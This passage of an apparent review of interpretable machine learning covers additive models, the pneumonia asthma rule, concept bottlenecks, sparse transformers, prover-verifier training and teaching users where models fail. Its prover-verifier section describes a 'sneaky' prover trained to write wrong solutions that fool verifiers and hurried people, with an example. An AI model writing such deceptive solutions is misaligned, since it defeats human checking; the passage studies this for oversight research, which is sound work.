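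A generalized additive model replaces each weight in a sum with a curve:

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f with one input is a curve that shows how that input raises or lowers the predicted risk across its range. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the curve would be U-shaped, so a doctor could see whether a rise in pressure would raise or lower each patient's predicted risk.

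One way to fit the curves is to start with flat lines. The program takes one input, finds a small step-shaped correction that reduces the remaining error, adds a fraction of it to that input's curve and moves on to the next input. After thousands of rounds, the steps add up to curves. The program then looks for pairs of inputs that together explain some of the remaining error and adds a term for each of the best few pairs.

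The age and lactate example shows why a model may need these pairs. Two separate curves can reproduce the risks for patients with neither factor or only one, but they would then predict a 49% risk for a patient with both, instead of 60%. Adding a term for the pair corrects this error. Doctors can read such a term as a coloured grid, though a model with dozens of grids would be hard to follow.

Points, trees and curves all need inputs that mean something to people, and a single pixel doesn't. A concept bottleneck model therefore has two parts. For an X-ray of a knee, a neural network first predicts concepts that a radiologist would use, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second part, often a weighted sum, predicts how severe the arthritis is from those concepts alone. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. Developers can train the two parts one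 after the other, or together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct the error, and the second part will recalculate the answer. But the first part is still a black box, and the list of concepts may leave out something important. If developers train both parts together with a small λ, the concept scores can also carry other information from the image, so they no longer mean exactly what their names suggest. Developers have built concept bottlenecks into language models too.

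### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. About one in ten did. According to Caruana (2017), the plan was to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and high-risk patients to hospital. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The rule was correct for the patients in the data. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model predicted deaths from facts about the patients but not the care they got, so it linked the better survival to asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

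An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Removing the rule would have made the model score worse on that test. The researchers had a more accurate neural network but decided not to use it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what similar patterns it contained.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms on the pneumonia data. Asthma had its own term, so experts could see the pattern and remove it without retraining the rest of the model. Removing the term only partly fixes the problem, because the model then ignores asthma, which should raise the predicted risk. Experts can't tell from the data by how much, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Other inputs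 correlated with asthma may also carry some of the pattern.

Reading the model was enough to catch the misleading rule because the doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. If patients with an unusual result on a new blood test had received better care, the same kind of rule might have looked like a discovery. A SHAP chart of the neural network might also have revealed the asthma pattern. But the researchers would have had to trust that the chart accurately reflected the network, and they could not have removed the pattern from the network as easily as they could delete a separate term from the simpler model.

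### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Part of the argument concerns faithfulness, which Afroogh and colleagues took up later. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that always matched the black box's outputs could be unfaithful. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so a simple rule about race might closely imitate a model that has no input for race. A defendant who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe the model had used race.

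Complicated models also have practical drawbacks. Clerks type the answers for COMPAS into a form. If they get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. Judges also often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to take it into account, but a judge who can't see the formula may not realise that it is missing. With 2HELPS2B, a doctor can see immediately that the patient's age isn't among the items.

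Rudin thinks business interests are a major obstacle to using interpretable models. COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its maker published it, but few courts would pay for a list of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed to justify a ban. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

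All this assumes that simple models can be accurate enough, and Rudin gives a reason why they often are. Suppose the best known model gets 15% of 1,000 test patients wrong. With a different sample of patients, that figure could easily have been 14% or 16%, so a model with 16% errors may be just as good. The models that come this close to the best one form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. When the data leave a lot of uncertainty, this set is large and varied, so there is a good chance it includes a simple model.

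If many models fit the data equally well, that is a reason to look for a simple one, though one may not exist. A small change in the data can also produce a different set of rules with the same accuracy, which makes a simple model's rules less informative about the world. Rudin sees an advantage in this, because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them. But they shouldn't treat its rules as findings about what causes the outcome.

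### What simplicity costs in accuracy

When the data is a table of meaningful facts, simple models are often almost as accurate as complex ones. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. The interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes.

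The seizure score has an AUC of 0.819, meaning that a random patient who had a seizure has an 81.9% chance of scoring higher than a random patient who didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Struck and colleagues also fitted a regression with no rounding and no limit on the number of inputs. It used 21 inputs and had an AUC of 0.837, so the simpler score ranks about two fewer pairs of patients correctly in every hundred.

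Doctors then asked for a quicker version, with at most four items and several other restrictions. Ustun and Rudin report an AUC of 0.801 for it, compared with 0.844 for a regression with 29 inputs. A five-item version reached 0.816, but the doctors decided that the extra item would take too long to check. Conventional rounding methods couldn't produce a score that met all the restrictions. Ustun and Rudin's improved versions could, but reached only about 0.75, so a team that had tried nothing else would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy a simple score loses. These comparisons may also underestimate that loss, because the regressions are weighted sums too, and a neural network might have done better than either.

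More recent evidence from organ transplantation is mixed. Salybekov, Yerkos and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics and Algorithms to Navigate AI's Emerging Role in Organ Transplantation*, note that machine learning sometimes does no better than Cox regression, a weighted sum that statisticians have long used to predict survival. But they also describe deep-learning models that predicted the survival of transplanted kidneys better than a standard index. The index covers only the donor's kidney, while the deep-learning models also use data on the recipient, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra information rather than the complexity.

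Simple models fall further behind complex ones on images and text. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that the studies in which AI first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace it. The Rashomon argument is also weaker here, because a clear photo of a dog leaves little doubt about the right label, and a simple model that often gets it wrong is clearly worse than the best one.

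Ustun and Rudin's five-item score for breast cancer can be so simple only because someone has already looked at the breast X-ray and described the mass in words. Four of the items describe the shape or edge of the mass, and the fifth is the patient's age. The score had an AUC of 0.843. An interpretable neural network by Barnett and colleagues, which Grote discusses, works from the image itself and reached about 0.84, roughly seven points below the radiologists. The patients were different, so the two models' figures aren't closely comparable.

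Barnett and colleagues' network compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training images, then adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that earlier networks of this kind, which identified birds by comparing heads or feathers, were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. BagNets add up the evidence from small patches of a photo and performed almost as well as the best networks on a standard test. In both designs, people can follow how the model combines the parts, but a deep network still has to recognise each part. Salybekov and colleagues describe software for heart biopsies that measures features such as the shape and arrangement of cells. A small set of these features reflected the severity of organ rejection better than the standard grades did.

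Simple models can handle some tasks with text. Ustun and Rudin's spam score adds points for dollar signs and the words "free" and "remove", and subtracts them for "HP" and "George", presumably the employer and first name of someone whose mail was in the data. It had an AUC of 0.928, though its predicted risks were off by 11.7 percentage points on average, the largest such error on their six datasets. Anyone who reads the score can see that it would need different words for another person's mail. But a model that answers medical questions needs to distinguish "the drug, not the placebo, worked" from "the placebo, not the drug, worked", and a sum of word counts can't do this because it ignores word order.

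### A conditional defence in medicine

Grote defends interpretable models in medicine as a way to find out whether a model will work at another hospital and to help clinicians decide when to overrule it. Deep networks work badly at other hospitals when they pick up accidental features of their training images. For example, some networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. A clinician can't easily tell when to overrule a network without knowing whether its reasons agree with medical knowledge.

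Grote separates strong interpretability, as in a regression or a short decision tree, from a moderate kind that combines deep learning with readable parts, as in BagNets or the breast X-ray network. The strong kind may not be feasible for many clinical tasks, so Grote's case for interpretable models relies mostly on the moderate kind. In response to worries about accuracy, Grote argues that researchers can use a complex model to discover which patterns matter and then build a simpler one for the clinic. Grote adds that some of the complex models' advantage may disappear in practice, because developers have tuned them to particular test datasets.

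If a real gap remains, Grote prefers a model that works predictably in different hospitals to one that excels under some conditions and fails badly under others. This is reasonable, but simplicity doesn't guarantee that a model will be stable. The coma model, also a short sum, predicted recovery less reliably in Guangzhou than in Beijing. With an interpretable model, people who know enough about the patients can look for the reason.

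Grote admits that the evidence for the moderate kind is incomplete. It was unclear how the breast X-ray network compared with an unrestricted one, or whether it would reduce doctors' errors. It also isn't obvious why a heat map built into a network's last layers should be more trustworthy than one that a separate program adds afterwards. One answer is that the network can use a built-in map to calculate its output, so changing the map would change the output. But this helps only with the step from the map to the output, because the layers that produce the map are as hard to follow as before.

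### When people see the whole formula

Grote's second purpose depends on whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

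In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. The people who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing the prediction. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. But the two groups followed the model's predictions equally closely on ordinary apartments. Both would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

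The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would follow the formula when it was wrong. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, and they also made larger errors on a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment gave similar results with lower prices that were closer to those in the rest of the country.

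In both experiments, the people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own estimates were the least accurate. The researchers noticed this only afterward, so it is weaker evidence than the results they set out to test. It does fit their explanation that people who are busy with a formula overlook what is odd about the apartment. Those who correctly worked out the model's high price may also have kept their own estimates close to it.

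In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Seeing the formula then made no clear difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. This supports the idea that the formula distracted people, although the warning also pointed directly at the problem.

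The participants were not property experts, and all four experiments used one kind of model for one task. A neurologist who has used 2HELPS2B for years may react differently to an unusual patient. The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the traps after reading it and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. But they had time to look for a weakness, while the participants were busy estimating a price. The researchers suggest that designers hide the formula until a user asks for it, warn users about unusual cases, and have them make their own estimate before they see the model's.

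## Making large neural networks and their answers simpler

A point score like 2HELPS2B can't write a letter to a patient or answer a question about a drug. Tasks like these need a large network, which developers can only partly simplify. They can train a small model to copy it, build one layer out of named concepts, remove most of its connections, or train it to write answers that are easier to check.

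### Copying a large model with a small one

A surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates a large one. Developers run the large model on many cases, record its outputs, and train something like a short decision tree to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. LIME builds a similar model around a single case, whereas a global surrogate is meant to cover all cases. The surrogate leaves out any behaviour of the large model that it is too small to reproduce.

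The obvious test is how often the two models agree, but a high figure can hide failure on the cases that matter. Suppose a hospital's model flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, and a surrogate tree flags 40:

| | Tree flags the patient | Tree doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Large model flags the patient | 20 | 30 |
| Large model doesn't | 20 | 930 |

The tree and the large model agree on 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%. But the tree misses 30 of the 50 patients the large model flags, so a doctor who used it to find out why a patient was flagged would usually find that the tree had not flagged that patient. A tree that never flagged anyone would also reach 95% agreement. Agreement is high because most patients are at low risk and both models identify them easily. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the patients the large model flags (40%) and the rest (98%).

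The tree and the large model may also give the same output for different reasons. In Rudin's example, a rule based on race imitates a model that has no input for race. The hospital could avoid both problems by using the tree to make the predictions, but it might lose accuracy. If the large model were right about 40 of the 50 patients on whom the two disagree, the tree would make 30 more mistakes per 1,000 patients.

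### Naming the concepts inside a language model

A short tree can't imitate a model that writes text, so some researchers change the network instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) gave language models a layer of named concepts, like the bone spurs in the knee X-ray model. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, they had ChatGPT list 248 relevant concepts, such as "overpriced". Another program scored how close each review was in meaning to each concept, and the researchers trained the network to reproduce those scores. The network computes the label from a weighted sum of its concept scores, so a user can see which concepts contributed most.

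The model classified 98.1% of the reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary version of the network. Its accuracy fell to 93.1% without a correction that Sun and colleagues made to the concept scores before training. They set a concept's score to zero if the concept belonged to a different label from the review's, so a negative review that praised the food would count as not praising it. This makes the concepts' meaning less clear, because it encourages the network to base its concept scores partly on the label it predicts.

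A user can also switch a concept off. When the researchers did this with "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as containing a complaint about price. In the other 21%, either that model missed the complaint or something else had activated the concept.

Writing text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer that isn't tied to named concepts. The network could then bypass the concepts by sending everything through this unnamed layer, so they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts there and trained the layer to make the classifier fail. When they turned up one concept, such as sport, the model wrote about it 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. Without the extra training,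 the range was 21% to 69%.

The text became less predictable to another language model, a rough sign that it was less fluent. On Yelp reviews, its perplexity, a measure of this unpredictability, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model (lower is better). Sun and colleagues consider such gaps harmless because garbled text scores around 500, and on one of the four datasets their model did slightly better than the ordinary one. But these text-writing models had very few concepts, 14 at most.

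Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a much larger attempt, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more that it formed during training, and a remainder for everything else. Each prediction splits exactly into contributions from these parts, and over 84% of the total comes from the concepts. That figure combines both kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much of an output a reader could trace to the named ones. The company reports that Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B with less training computation, but both models date from 2023. As with the knee X-rays, the layers that calculate the concepts are still a black box.

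### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the inner layers of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, readable. A transformer's weights set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are in use, and a single unit may take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

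The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could do the task. They did this by freezing as many units as possible at their average values without spoiling the model's performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

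Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Because this average shrinks as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. That the researchers could predict errors on inputs they hadn't tried is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

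Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting a single circuit took a researcher about a day. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, unlike those in ordinary models. This may make the circuits easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the computation the models need.

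Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal values into the other's, so that the sparse model acts as a surrogate that copies the ordinary model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest building such surrogates only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because copying everything a large model does would take too much computing power.

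### Training a model to write answers people can check

Someone who only needs to know whether an answer is right may not have to understand the network. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and tested whether the training also made the solutions easier for people to check. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers.

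OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that rewarding a strong model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to read. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

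The new method uses a strong model, called the prover, and a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. The training goes like this:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. They then instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", chosen at random. In the helpful role, it gets a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it gets a high reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
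4. They add the new solutions to the training data, go back to the original versions of both models and repeat the process.

Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If s is above zero, then

reward = s if the solution fits the role, and −s if it doesn't

A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong. If s is zero or less, the reward is −1. The sneaky role exists because a verifier trained only on ordinary mistakes would be easy to fool. Whenever the prover finds a trick that works, the next verifier trains on examples of it.

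In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The second step follows correctly from the first, so a hurried reader could easily miss that Shawna should be 9 and her father 45.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect on people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds of training, the contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the prover solved far more problems than the original model, and its helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. In a smaller pilot, ten participants got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds. But they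 saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If this finding is right, the method also produces a model that is good at writing errors people miss.

Training for readability made the model somewhat less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. OpenAI says that the helpful prover kept half of the improvement that training for correctness alone would have given. Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with a ten-thousandth of its computation. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

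Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two jobs. One model, the solver, was trained only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, got 22.3%.

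The translator therefore avoids almost all of the loss, at least with these models, which were much smaller than the ones Kirchner and colleagues used. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the text became shorter and more structured. They also say the older method may have done badly in their experiment partly because its prover had no separate space to reason before writing a proof. The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, not its reasoning, so a reader can check the solution but can't assume the solver used the same steps.

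This kind of training comes close to meeting Fok and Weld's requirement that an explanation should let people verify the answer. But it needs many problems with known answers, and reasons that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as a counterexample, because people can recognise a face but find it hard to say how. The researchers tested only easy maths problems, so it isn't clear that the method would help a doctor check a diagnosis.

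### A proof that nobody can read

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an answer completely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

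To be certain of the result, a mathematician has to check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works, but doesn't have to follow the millions of lines of the proof. Alpöge wrote online, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". He also bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers.

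How much this matters depends on what a mathematician wants to do with the proof. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and anyone who wants to use one now needs only to know that the hypothesis is true. Someone who hopes to settle a different conjecture in a similar way has to know which ideas make the proof work and whether they apply to that conjecture. A shorter proof may help, but somebody still has to find the ideas in it.

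No program can check an AI's diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof, so a doctor has to decide whether to believe it partly by judging the reasons for it. That takes knowledge of both medicine and how the AI tends to fail.

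## Training users to draw the right conclusions

Doctors spend years learning medicine, but few employers require or test the skills needed to evaluate an AI system, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026). Onboarding could teach doctors how AI models work in general, what a particular model is bad at and how to read its explanations. Users also need enough subject knowledge to judge the outputs, which usually takes much longer to learn.

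A general course might teach doctors how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If only 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, there will be 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a patient with an alarm has only about a 30% chance of being ill. The course could also explain that a model may do worse on patients unlike those it was trained on, and that a language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

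Some training teaches users about one particular model. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave users a one-page "human-AI card" that listed a model's inputs, outputs, training data and accuracy. One card described a model that looks for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads. The model was correct on 78% of the photos overall, but on only 62% of those with one to four traffic lights. Someone who knew only the overall figure would trust the model too much on those photos.

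Teaching users how to read explanations could prevent mistakes like those in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. For example, one sentence is enough to explain that a bar chart of feature importance doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk. Subject knowledge can matter more than this training, as it did with the asthma rule.

### Finding a model's weak spots

Users find it hard to work out a model's weaknesses for themselves. In an earlier study by Mozannar's group, participants looked at examples of an AI's errors and described the pattern in their own words. Only half of them described it correctly, and they did better at the task afterwards than those who got it wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to find the patterns automatically and teach them to users. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide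 this method into four stages:

1. Run the model on cases with known answers and look for groups of similar cases where it often fails.
2. Describe in words what the cases in each group have in common.
3. Turn the descriptions into advice, such as not to use the model for equations with one unknown, and teach it with practice questions.
4. Test whether the users have improved.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model fails often enough when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues measure these with

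coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 45 of these errors are in a group of 90 similar cases. The group's coverage, or share of all errors, is 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5%. Its error ratio, the number of wrong cases divided by the number of correct ones, is 45 ÷ 45 = 1.0. The error ratio for all 1,000 cases is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25, so the model does much worse in this group than it does overall.

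Coverage alone would favour groups that are too broad. "Complex problems" might include nearly all of a model's errors, but also hundreds of cases it gets right, so a warning about them would help little. A high error ratio alone would favour tiny groups that users might never encounter. The right threshold for each measure depends on the task. An error ratio of 0.33 means that one answer in four is wrong, which might not justify a warning for a quiz but could easily justify one for a diagnosis.

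Neither formula includes how often the users would be right without the model, which determines whether they should follow the advice. In the example, the model alone gets 800 cases right. If users ignore it in the group of 90 and get 63 of those right themselves, the total rises to 755 + 63 = 818. If they get only 36 right, it falls to 791, even though they have correctly learned where the model is weak. Ignoring the model in a group improves accuracy only if

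user's own accuracy in the group > 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio)

Users need to be right more than half the time if the error ratio is 1.0, and more than two thirds of the time if it is 0.5, the threshold that Stringham and colleagues use in their analysis.

### Lessons about traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues take users' ability into account from the start. For the traffic-light task, they first had 25 people judge photos with and without the AI, and recorded when they used its answer. Their program then looked for groups of similar photos where people would do better if they used the AI either more often or less often.

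A language model wrote a description of each group of photos, and the program searched for photos that showed where the description was wrong. One group showed empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic. The program found a photo of a busy city street at night that matched the description but wasn't in the group, and a photo in the group that didn't match it well. After two rounds of corrections, the description included the empty road.

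Each lesson began with a photo from one group. Participants judged it with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the group, advice on whether to use the AI for such photos, the accuracy of people and the AI, and more photos. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on this task and on multiple-choice exam questions in various subjects. The AI for the photos was Faster R-CNN, an object-recognition network from 2015, and the AI for the questions was GPT-3.5-turbo, which also explained each answer in one sentence. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light experiment. Everyone who worked with an AI saw the human-AI card, so the comparison measures what the lessons added to it. Some participants also saw the relevant advice on screen while they worked.

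| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

With traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with the AI and got feedback on examples chosen by an older method, but received no descriptions or advice. Their accuracy reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the improvement wasn't just due to practice, but the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could easily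 be chance.

The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the AI was so much better than the participants. People who are right 52.8% of the time do better by ignoring the AI only where it is wrong more than about 47% of the time, assuming they do no worse on those questions than on the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations also often revealed problems to people without training, for instance when the AI wrote that a question didn't contain enough information to answer it.

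On-screen advice didn't help in either task. On the questions, people who saw the advice without having had the lessons were about five points less accurate than people who saw no advice, and took six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy might be due to chance, but there is no sign that users can skip the lessons and just follow the advice as it appears.

### Predicting errors without fixing them

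Stringham and colleagues tested whether the lessons about GPT-3.5-turbo had failed because its errors were too varied to form a pattern worth teaching. They used the exam questions' existing subject labels and a second set of 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it tests. They found patterns, at least in the exam questions. In the maths part, GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 in every subject. In the health part, two subjects had ratios above 0.5 and accounted for 36.7% of its errors.

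Stringham and colleagues next tested whether the software had described the patterns badly. They generated descriptions with several methods and used another AI model to score how well these matched the known patterns, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of errors, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o a list of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with scores often close to 4.

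Stringham and colleagues also questioned whether team accuracy shows what users have learned. A student may know that the AI is unreliable on a statistics question but use its answer anyway because they have no idea how to solve it. Team accuracy would then stay the same even though the student had learned the lesson. The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns from the earlier study, and asked again about the same questions. Participants didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

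After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the AI would fail. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between participants, and very unlikely to be due to chance. People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it by 11. Participants improved even though the descriptions came from the method that Stringham and colleagues had just found to be inaccurate.

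Some participants were still right only a quarter of the time, and the lessons made certain predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths. It fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Accuracy also rose from zero to 63% on questions chosen because they matched none of the patterns, so part of the overall improvement may reflect a general change in people's willingness to use the AI rather than an ability to recognise the patterns.

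The experiment had no control group that saw the questions twice without lessons in between. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with six online workers, only two of whom clearly understood the task. The experiment also didn't measure team accuracy again, so the finding that lessons about a language model don't improve team accuracy still comes only from Mozannar and colleagues.

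A hospital could benefit somewhat from doctors who can predict the AI's errors, even if they can't correct them. A doctor who recognises a case that the AI handles badly can order another test or ask a specialist. Participants in these experiments had no such option, and Stringham and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to help people who know they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task alone.

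### General lessons in AI

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) compared short tutorials that people took before making decisions with a model's help. The tutorials varied in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the specific model in use. People who were good at the task overrelied less after a tutorial about the specific model. No tutorial changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model. This fits the calculation above, since a warning is useful mainly to someone who has a better answer of their own.

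Measuring what people learn from a general course is hard. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, studied a US Navy programme that taught trainees to operate robots and included six units on using AI. The trainees got better at applied tasks, such as choosing and labelling training data for a robot's vision system. Their scores on a general AI literacy test didn't improve and mostly didn't predict who would do well at the tasks.

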